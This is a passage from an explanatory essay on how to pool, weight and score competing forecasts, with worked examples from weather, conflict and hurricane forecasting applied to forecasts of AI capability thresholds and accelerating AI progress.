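Bayesian model averaging uses the linear formula but takes its weights from past performance. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, write the pooled distribution for a quantity y, such as tomorrow's temperature, as:

p(y) = w₁g₁(y | f₁) + w₂g₂(y | f₂) + … + w_K g_K(y | f_K)

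Each f is one model's forecast, and g is a probability distribution around that forecast after correcting for the model's usual bias. The weight w is the probability, based on recent results, that this model is the best of the K.

| Rule | Assumption | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | One of the models is roughly right, but nobody knows which | The models make incompatible assumptions, or an extreme forecast might be a mistake |
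| Mean of log-odds | The models are noisy readings of much the same evidence | Each model is well calibrated, even near 0% and 100% |
| Bayesian model averaging | Past skill predicts future skill | There are many past outcomes of the same kind |

The first two rules differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. If the theory-based model gave 0.02% instead of 2%, the linear pool would fall only from 31% to 30%, but the mean of log-odds would fall from 15% to 1.7%. A forecast of exactly zero would make the log-odds result zero whatever the other model gave, which is a serious flaw if the zero comes from a faulty assumption. But the linear pool gives a zero too little influence if it comes from solid knowledge, such as the opening date of a laboratory that the capability requires.

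Neither rule treats the forecasts as independent evidence. Suppose two models start from even odds, and a separate piece of evidence raises each model's probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Combining both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, but both kinds of average give 80%. This caution suits AI forecasts because the models behind them share so much evidence.

For the 60% and 2% forecasts, the linear pool is the safer default. A forecast as low as 2% requires confidence in both the theory's requirement and its growth rates, and Cotra's 2020 model was overconfident about growth rates. A better option is to examine the 2% forecast before pooling. If the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory's main assumption is wrong, and would put the chance of a crossing at 30% in that case, the corrected forecast is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. The linear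 pool then gives 34% and the mean of log-odds gives 26%. The correction halves the gap between the two rules, from 16 percentage points to 8.

A linear pool of whole distributions also shows how wide the final range should be. Raftery and colleagues split the pooled forecast's variance into variance between the models and variance within them. If two equally weighted models centre on 2028 and 2034, with standard deviations of one and two years, the variance between them is 3² = 9 and the average variance within them is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The pooled standard deviation is therefore √11.5, or about 3.4 years.

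Forecasters who report only the spread between models leave out the uncertainty within each model. Raftery and colleagues studied a five-member ensemble of temperature forecasts for the north-western United States. Five forecasts divide the temperature scale into six intervals, four of them inside the ensemble's range, so if the ensemble were calibrated, the real temperature would fall within that range 67% of the time. It did so only 29% of the time. Five models that all forecast a dangerous AI capability between 2028 and 2032 therefore don't justify much confidence that the real date lies in that range.

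### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Raftery and colleagues used a weighted average to combine temperature forecasts. Its errors were 7% smaller than those of the best individual forecast and 8% smaller than those of the unweighted average. They could re-estimate the weights from a moving 25-day window of results at many sites. Weights estimated from only a few outcomes depend heavily on luck.

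In the running example, suppose that three earlier questions have closed. The trend model gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, and the theory-based model gave them 50%, 40% and 30%. Multiplying each model's probabilities together gives 0.21 and 0.06. If the two models started with equal weights, Bayesian model averaging now gives the trend model 78% of the weight, and the pooled forecast is 47%. Then a fourth question closes with an outcome to which the trend model gave 10% and the theory-based model 80%. This one result reduces the trend model's weight to 30% and more than halves the pooled forecast, to 20%.

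Weigel describes a test of the same problem on 40 years of seasonal temperature forecasts from two models. The equally weighted average was substantially better than either model alone. Weights estimated from all 40 years improved the forecast further, but weights estimated from less than 20 years produced a worse forecast than equal weights. AI forecasters have far fewer than 20 independent outcomes for dangerous capability thresholds.

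Climate projections are a closer comparison, because climate scientists can't wait decades to see which model was right. Weigel points out that they have already used past observations to tune their models, so a good fit to those observations is a weak test. Many studies have found only a weak relation between how well a model reproduces today's climate and what it projects. Some processes that are small now, such as the effects of warming on the carbon cycle, could become important later. AI's contribution to its own development is a similar process. It was too small before 2025 to show which models represent it well, but it could dominate AI progress over the next few years. Weights based on earlier accuracy would therefore mostly reflect how well the models represent other processes.

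### What happened in conflict forecasting

Equal weighting still requires some care over which models to include, as Hegre, Allansson and colleagues found with the VIEWS early-warning system. Their 2019 paper, *ViEWS*, averaged 24 models for countries and 30 for the 55-kilometre squares that HydraNet also uses. Some models covered one theme, such as protest or the economy, and others combined several. The table compares the averages with single models that used all the main themes, for violence in Africa that involved a state from 2015 to 2017.

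| Unit | Forecast | AUC | Average precision | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | All-themes model | 0.91 | 0.245 | 0.0065 |
| | Ensemble | 0.95 | 0.277 | 0.0062 |
| Countries | All-themes model | 0.94 | 0.807 | 0.069 |
| | Ensemble | 0.96 | 0.869 | 0.093 |

Averaging improved every measure for the squares. For countries, the ensemble ranked cases better but had a worse Brier score. The country comparison exaggerates the benefit of averaging, because the single models all used one estimation method while the ensemble included models that used two others, and some of the gain may have come from those models being better.

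Hegre and colleagues suggested that the country ensemble's Brier score was worse because it gave more high probabilities. *ViEWS2020*, by Hegre, Bell and colleagues, which describes a revision of the system, points to a different explanation. It reports that the old country ensemble had given very few probabilities above 75% or below 5%. A few poor models with full weight had pulled the forecasts towards the middle, so the ensemble overestimated the risk that existing conflicts would continue and underestimated the risk in peaceful countries.

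The team removed weak models, added new ones and adopted a form of Bayesian model averaging for its country forecasts. On a like-for-like test, average precision for violence involving a state rose from 0.838 to 0.864, and the Brier score improved from 0.097 to 0.075. The new models account for some of the improvement, but the weighted average also beat an unweighted average of the same models. Weighting did not help the forecasts for squares, so the team kept the unweighted average there. In 2019, weighting had not consistently helped for countries either. It began to help after the team found a way to get many more test forecasts from the same years of data.

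Weighting also let Hegre and colleagues keep specialized models. One forecasts only the start of new conflicts, so it scores poorly on a test dominated by continuing wars, but it is the best at identifying a conflict's first month. With equal weights, such a model would make the rest of the forecast less accurate. However, the team cautions that the method divides weight somewhat arbitrarily between similar models, so a low weight doesn't prove that a model is useless.

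*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest, with less encouraging results, in which 13 teams forecast monthly deaths in armed conflict from July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025 PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge, reported that the organisers' own benchmark led the rankings for both countries and squares. In an earlier contest, most entries had lost to a forecast of no change. A pool of sophisticated models therefore still needs to be compared with a simple benchmark.

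*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), from one of the leading teams, reports that a model trained on all regions scored about the same alone as when combined with models trained on separate regions. The regional models alone did only slightly worse. The two kinds of model probably made similar mistakes, since both learned from records of the same conflicts.

### What happened in hurricane forecasting

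Hurricane forecasters have long averaged separate forecasts, and since 2025 they have been able to compare those averages with an AI model's forecasts. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors, in nautical miles, in the forecast position of Atlantic storms in 2025.

| Forecast | 24 hours ahead | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
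| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| HCCA, a weighted and bias-corrected average | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| TVCA, a plain average | 36.2 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
| ECMWF's physics model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |

At 72 hours, both averages beat ECMWF's model, but the AI model's error was a third smaller than the plain average's. At 120 hours, the weighted average was best. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the averages did better than any individual model in the comparison, but DeepMind's model was not included.

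Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, as of 6 September, the AI model was again the year's most accurate on storm tracks, with errors up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. HCCA was the most accurate on wind strength. When one model stays much more accurate than the others over many forecasts, weighting them all equally gives up some of that accuracy.

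These results don't measure how adding an AI model changes an average forecast. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* reports that AI and physics models make different types of errors, which is a reason to expect that adding one would help. A research summary quoted in *WeatherNext* reports that adding DeepMind's model to a weighted average substantially improved the average.

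### AI models that share their data

AI forecasters can't assume that their models' errors are so different. For two models with standard errors σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the plain average has:

variance = (σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4

If the models are equally good, the standard error of the average is σ√((1 + ρ)/2). The table assumes that each model typically misses the date by three years. The last column applies the formula to unequal models and gives the point at which averaging in the worse model makes the forecast less accurate than using the better model alone.

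| Correlation | Error with two models | Error with ten models | Averaging two models does harm if the worse one's error is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | 1.73 times the better one's |
| 0.5 | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.30 times |
| 0.8 | 2.8 years | 2.7 years | 1.11 times |

With a correlation of 0.8, ten models are less accurate than two independent ones.

Many AI forecasts depend on METR's measurements. These forecasts include simple extrapolations of the time horizon, the AI Futures Model, and Ho and colleagues' conversion from general capability to task length. If METR's tidy tasks overstate progress on ordinary work, all of these forecasts will tend to be too early. Cotra's model and the Direct Approach have less in common with them, but both need projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms, so a collapse in investment would make them less accurate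 too.

*The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) describes a forecast that averages in two stages to keep many similar forecasts from dominating the result. PollyVote first averages within each of four groups: polls, people's expectations of who will win, statistical models and naive forecasts. It then averages the four results. A hundred new polls would make the poll average more precise but would not increase its share of the final forecast. According to PollyVote's *Evidence-based election forecasting since 2004*, the project had covered nine elections in three countries by 2022, which is too few to establish precise weights for the groups.

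The same method would work for AI. Suppose three models based on METR's data give 55%, 60% and 65% for the threshold in the running example, and the theory-based model still gives 2%. A plain average of all four is 45.5%. Averaging the three related models first gives 60%, and averaging that with the 2% gives 31%, as before. The related models should be averaged first because publishing two more versions of the same trend should not raise the forecast by 14.5 points.

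Attempts to combine AI timeline models have had to set weights by judgement. Epoch AI did this in a 2023 review of published models, though later measurements have made most of those models out of date. AI Futures Project did the same in August 2026 with its three routes to an Automated Coder. Judgement is reasonable when there are no outcomes to learn from, but no set of weights can remove an error that all the forecasts share.

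The choice of models can matter as much as the weights. Weigel notes that climate ensembles usually contain whichever models research centres happen to have run, and that adding or removing one often changes the range considerably. The set of published AI forecasts is similarly accidental, so a forecaster should recalculate the pool leaving out each group of related models in turn, and publish those results beside the main one. In the running example, the pooled forecast is 31%, but it is 60% without the theory-based model and 2% without the trend models. A reader who sees only the 31% would not know how much the two approaches disagree.

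## Recognising that the process has changed

Every way of combining forecasts assumes that some relation found in past data will continue to hold. After a structural change, meaning a change in the process that generates the data, relations fitted to past data no longer hold, and all the models in an ensemble can be wrong at once.

### A model that stopped working

The clearest example is the four-input model of political instability by Goldstone and colleagues. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, ran it again with newer data. For 1995 to 2004, the model placed 85.7% of instability onsets in the highest-risk fifth of countries. For 2005 to 2014, it placed only 35.3% there, compared with the 20% expected from a random ranking.

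The earlier figure was probably too good because Goldstone and colleagues had used most of that decade's data to choose the inputs, but this doesn't explain the whole pattern. When Bowlsby and colleagues also tested the model on a moving ten-year window, its predictive power varied substantially and peaked in the decade that the original study had used as its test. The model did worse on the years before 1995, even though data from those years had also helped to choose the inputs.

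The decline remained when Bowlsby and colleagues left out the Arab uprisings. These could have explained it, because they struck autocracies, which the model rates as relatively safe. The researchers found similar problems in two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of the onset and continuation of armed conflict. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. For example, if partial democracies split between factions became more stable, a model with the old weights would keep putting them in its top fifth. They also warn against treating a model's predictive success as proof of the theory behind it.

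Someone using the model at the time would have needed years to notice the decline. The 35.3% figure is consistent with six out of 17 onsets, which would put the total at 1.7 onsets a year. Suppose a forecaster in 2005 gave a 10% chance that the share of onsets in the top fifth had fallen from 86% to 35%. Each onset outside the top fifth would multiply the odds that the share had fallen by 4.5, and each one inside it would multiply them by 0.4. At the observed proportion of onsets inside and outside the top fifth, the forecaster would need about seven onsets, or four years, to become 90% sure.

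### How much of the past to keep

Econometricians have several standard responses to structural change, and all of them make forecasts noisier. The simplest is a rolling window, which fits the model only to recent data. For a trend line through evenly spaced measurements:

standard error of the slope ≈ σ × √12 / (T × √n)

σ is the typical scatter around the line, T is the length of the window and n is the number of measurements in it. Halving the window halves both T and n, so the standard error becomes 2.8 times as large.

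The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that keeping some data from before a break can improve a forecast, even if the forecaster knows when the break happened. Suppose the old growth rate is known exactly and the new one differs from it by g. If an estimate of the new rate from the new data alone has a standard error of g, averaging that estimate with the old rate reduces the typical error to 0.71g. The best mixture depends on g, which the forecaster doesn't know. In practice, the forecaster can instead average forecasts made from data windows of several lengths. This avoids relying on one badly chosen window, but after a real break, the longer windows make the average slow to adjust.

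Forecasters can also discount old data gradually. If each measurement gets 20% less weight than the one after it, the weighted average of a long record is as noisy as a plain average of nine measurements, no matter how many older measurements it includes.

In their work on why economic forecasts fail, Michael Clements and David Hendry emphasise sudden shifts in a series' average level or growth rate. One remedy is to add the model's latest error to its next forecast. This works well after a real shift, but if the latest error was only noise and errors are independent, it makes the typical error 41% larger.

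Before choosing a remedy, a forecaster can test whether anything has changed. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's test for "forecast breakdowns" compares a model's errors on new data with its errors on the data used to fit it. Other tests find the date at which splitting the trend in two most improves the fit. Ho and colleagues tried this kind of test on simulated AI benchmark scores. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations without one, and in up to 54% under some conditions. At the average rate, even if the test detected every real doubling, a positive result would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a doubling from 10% to only 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to decide what to investigate further.

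### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. METR's original study of time horizons covered models up to early 2025 and found that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four during 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) compared the trend on its old and new sets of tasks. The last column of the table converts the new doubling times into annual growth.

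| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of starting year changes the yearly growth almost fivefold. The choice of tasks also matters. For models since 2023, the 95% range for the doubling time was 129 to 211 days on the old tasks, which includes the long-run figure of 196, but 107 to 161 days on the new tasks, which excludes it. The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of which were the best when released.

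Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale itself, which Fithian found has an easy stretch between about two and 30 minutes of human time. The best models crossed that stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. But the horizon kept growing fast afterwards, from one hour to GPT-6 Astra's working week in about 18 months. That is 5.3 doublings, or one every three and a half months.

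Other measures also show an acceleration. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier data on each of four measures of AI capability, then compared how well they predicted the following six months. On three measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on this measure, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

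Ho and colleagues found a break in their combined capability scale in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69. That was five months before o1 was released, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation unless the estimated date is wrong. Some of the difference between the two rates also comes from a slow year before the break. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 1.67 a year later.

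The combined evidence makes a real acceleration likely in programming and mathematics, probably by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The evidence for other fields is much weaker.

Later models provide a rough test of the windows in METR's table. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the new tasks. Extended from there to September 2026, the trend since 2019 gives 14 hours, the trend since 2023 gives 24, and the trend since 2024 gives 48. Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, is closest to the 48-hour forecast, which uses the shortest window. Averaging the number of doublings in the three forecasts would have given 25 hours. However, this is only one outcome, and Opus 4.5's horizon could have been between 2.8 and 12 hours.

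Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Since growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours and gave a 20% chance to a horizon above about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Astra reached about 40 hours with nearly four months of the year left.

### Another break in 2026

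Progress may have changed pace again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, based partly on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Progress on that index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The evidence that METR found most informative often had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outside forecasters can't check the main grounds for the estimate.

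The estimated speed-up depends heavily on where the analyst places the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's index up to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the break at Opus 4.5, yearly growth rises from 15.5 points to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 points to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Mythos Preview scored about 161. A year later, the score would be about 177 if this was a one-off jump and the old pace then returned, or about 228 if the steepest slope continued.

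More recent data make a single jump less likely. Mowshowitz notes that one could still argue from public models alone that Mythos was a jump and the underlying pace was unchanged, but the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that explanation. A forecaster who sees only public models may therefore recognise a break in the trend months after the developer does.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam adds that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations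 of METR's chart predicted.

### How far one year's growth should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster considers two regimes, one in which the time horizon doubles every seven months and one in which it doubles every four. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 3.3-fold (2^(12/7)) in the slower regime and 8-fold (2^(12/4)) in the faster one. The forecaster gives the faster regime a prior probability of 10%, and the measured growth turns out to be 6-fold.

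In doublings, the forecasts are 1.71 and 3, and the result is 2.58. The slow forecast misses by 0.87 and the fast one by 0.42. If the typical error is 0.6 doublings and follows a normal distribution:

evidence ratio = exp(((0.87/0.6)² − (0.42/0.6)²)/2) ≈ 2.3

The result is 2.3 times as likely under the faster regime. This raises the odds of that regime from 1:9 to about 1:4, and its probability from 10% to only 20%, even though 6-fold growth sounds much closer to 8-fold than to 3.3-fold.

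An error of 0.6 doublings in yearly growth is not a pessimistic assumption. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, implies a standard error of about 0.5 doublings for one measurement, and an estimate of yearly growth combines the errors of two measurements.

If the measurement error were 0.3 doublings instead of 0.6, the same result would raise the probability to 74%. A second year of data would also raise it to 74% if the horizon grew 36-fold over the two years and the error stayed at 0.6, because the two forecasts would then be twice as far apart.

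The updated probabilities also depend on which regimes the forecaster includes. A five-month doubling time implies 5.3-fold growth, which fits the result better than either of the original options. If the forecaster had started with 60% on seven months, 30% on five and 10% on four, the updated probabilities would be 36%, 50% and 14%. With only the original two regimes, the forecaster would have counted some of the evidence for moderately faster growth as evidence for the fastest.

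### Breaks that theorists announced

Forecasters can anticipate a break in a trend by reasoning about its causes, but not by extending the trend alone. When Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to 2028, they noted that slower growth in computing power or AI contributing to its own development could make the forecast wrong. Within a year, METR concluded that AI was probably causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The theoretical warning about AI's contribution was right, but forecasters had underestimated the size of the effect. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

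Other warnings of a change have turned out to be wrong. ryan_greenblatt describes reasonably compelling arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025 because of a large expansion of reinforcement learning. If these had been right, time horizons might have reached eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Growth was faster than before, but there was no very large jump. The slowdowns expected from limits on reinforcement learning, data and electricity have not appeared so far either.

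These cases are too few to show how often such warnings are right, and people probably remember the dramatic ones best. Even so, a warning based on a plausible cause should change the prior, and this use of theory matters most when the data are ambiguous. If a forecaster thought one in three such warnings came true, the 6-fold result in the example would raise the probability of the faster regime from 33% to 53%, instead of from 10% to 20%.

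A warning is useful only if it specifies roughly when the break will come, how large it will be and which measurement will change first. "Progress will slow when data run out" is consistent with almost any result. A claim that shortages of computing power will prevent AI from speeding up research is easier to test. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up rules out the strongest versions of this claim, but not a shortage that takes effect later.

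### What to monitor, and when to change the weights

Some signs of change appear before new models do, while others help show how far a change has spread:

- Computing capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. A fall in additions would warn of slower growth in training and experiments later.
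- General capability, compared with a trend fixed in advance. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra.
- The speed-up of researchers. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12-fold. Cotra points out that it must keep rising to sustain faster progress, because new improvements get harder to find. If it levels off while growth in computing power stays the same, progress should slow.
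- Performance on work that is hard to check. If METR's researchers start finding AI-designed evaluations useful, the acceleration has probably spread beyond programming and mathematics.
- Revenue, which pays for more computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

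The growth rate of a total such as revenue can rise even if the growth rates of its parts don't. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with 80% of combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 20% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third. A forecaster should therefore check each company separately before concluding that the process has changed.

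For updating the weights of competing models, a cautious rule is:

1. Before each new result, record every model's forecast and error range.
2. Update the weights by Bayesian model averaging, using the probability each model gave to the result.
3. Move the weights a tenth of the way back towards equality. With K models, new weight = 0.9 × updated weight + 0.1/K.
4. Treat results that share a likely source of error, such as two benchmarks built from similar tasks, as one result.
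5. If a result falls outside every model's 95% range, investigate the measurement. If it holds up, widen the forecast and rebuild the models, because reweighting can't fix a set that contains no good model.

In the two-regime example, step 3 changes the faster regime's weight from 20% to 23%. The step mainly serves to keep a model available after it has performed badly for a long time. Suppose years of slow growth have reduced the faster regime's weight to 0.1%, and then a result arrives that is 26 times as likely under that regime. Without step 3, its weight would rise to only 2.5%. With two models, step 3 would have kept the weight at 5% or more, and the same result would raise it to at least 58% before the next move towards equality. The drawback is that a wrong model always keeps some weight. The one-tenth is a judgement about how often the process changes, so the forecaster should set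 it before seeing the results.

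## Scoring a combined forecast

A combined forecast takes more work than a trend line, so forecasters should check whether it is also more accurate. The fair comparison is with the best single model they could have picked in advance. Beating the average accuracy of the component models is too easy, as the running example shows. The trend model gave a 60% chance that AI would cross the threshold within two years, the theory-based model gave 2%, and the linear pool gave 31%.

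| Forecast | Brier score if AI crosses the threshold | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trend model, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Theory-based model, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Linear pool, 31% | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The two models' Brier scores average 0.56 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, and the pool's score is 0.08 lower than the average in each case. This was certain in advance because the Brier score is a squared error and so obeys Weigel's rule for averages. However, the pool is worth using only if it has the lowest total score over many questions.

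### Backtests from several starting dates

Forecasters can publish each model's forecast, the rule for combining the forecasts and any final adjustment before anyone knows the outcome. Outcomes arrive slowly, so forecasters also need backtests, but a backtest from a single date can mislead. The table gives invented errors, in doublings, for one-year forecasts of a time horizon. A positive number means the horizon grew more than forecast.

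| Forecast made at the start of | Plain trend | Theory | Average of the two | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Average |
| 2023 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 | Average |
| 2024 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 | Theory |
| 2025 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.8 | Trend |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Average |

A forecaster would choose the theory if they tested only from 2024, but the trend if they tested only from 2025. The average scores best overall because the two models erred in opposite directions in the first two years. In the last two years, both models predicted progress that was too slow, so averaging them did not help.

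At each starting date, the forecaster has to redo every step, including the choice of weights, using only the data available then. The theory is the hardest part to redo, because someone who devises one in 2026 already knows how fast AI progressed in 2024 and may have shaped the theory to fit. A fair backtest of Cotra's 2020 model can therefore start in 2021, but the AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, has only about a year of outcomes to test it against. Forecasts made with language models have the same weakness. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming these models match the best human forecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known, and many of these papers report leaks.

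A live contest avoids these problems. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 papers, describes one that the European weather centre ECMWF ran in 2025 for forecasts several weeks ahead. The winning system applied a learned correction to both ECMWF's physics model and its AI model, and it beat six forecasting centres and the AI model alone. Most hybrid studies in the review compare the hybrid only with the physics model it started from, which is an easier test.

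### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Some scores give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and receives a penalty equal to the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Forecasting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, while forecasting 100% gives only 0.30. The Brier score squares the gap, so the expected penalty is 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can never expect to do better by stating a probability they don't believe.

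The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores a forecast of a date by summing the Brier score over every possible deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will cross a threshold by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2029 and 100% by the end of 2030. If AI crosses it in 2028, the score is 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.2² + 0², or 0.33. A forecaster who was certain of 2030 would score 2, because the forecast was two years off. Scoring can also begin before the crossing, because each year that ends without a crossing fixes another term in the sum.

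### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster, by asking who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show why this is misleading. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part, and compared three forecasts: the best possible forecast, the long-run average, and the best possible forecast plus 2.5.

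| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The deliberately exaggerated forecast is ten times worse overall but scores better on the extreme cases. Scoring only the cases that turned out to be extreme leaves out all the false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster looks skilful.

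The same would happen with AI thresholds. Suppose AI crosses two of 20 thresholds within a year, after an alarmist gave each a 95% chance and a calibrated forecaster gave each 10%. On the two that were crossed, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.0025 and the calibrated forecaster's is 0.81. Across all 20, the alarmist's score is 0.81 and the calibrated forecaster's is 0.09. A review of who foresaw Astra's hacking ability would need to include the same people's forecasts for thresholds that AI has not reached. Forecasters can safely group cases by predicted probability, for example by examining every forecast above 50%, because that includes the false alarms.

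### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In April 2026, a study seemed to show that theory-based models do better than data-driven ones in unprecedented conditions. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, HRES, with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They looked for places where the weather in 2020 broke that month's record from 1979 to 2017, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

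The AI models mostly did better than HRES on ordinary days, but HRES did better on all three kinds of record at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma, so they also tested how well the models predicted whether a record would fall, counting false alarms, and repeated the comparison on cases selected by forecast. HRES still did better in both checks.

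Zhang later co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which complicates this result. It compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records in 2022. HRES again had the lowest error when only the records that occurred were scored. On a score that also counts false alarms, Aurora was generally best, and HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer ranges. How often each model predicted a heat record explains the difference. The table restates the study's rates as counts for every 100 heat records that occurred.

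| Model | Records predicted | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |

HRES catches 26 more records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. The second score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about records, and that most of the difference came from calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, recalibrated all the forecasts before comparing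 them and found that AI models were the most informative in most settings.

Part of the problem is that HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, whereas these AI models learned to forecast something close to the average of all possible courses. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the temperature will be two degrees above the record and a 70% chance that it will be two degrees below. The average is 0.8 degrees below the record, so a model that forecasts the average will not predict a record, even if it has estimated the odds correctly.

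In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoided this mismatch by comparing ensembles. They tested two AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics ensemble after a simple statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every run |
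|---|---|---|
| Physics | Baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

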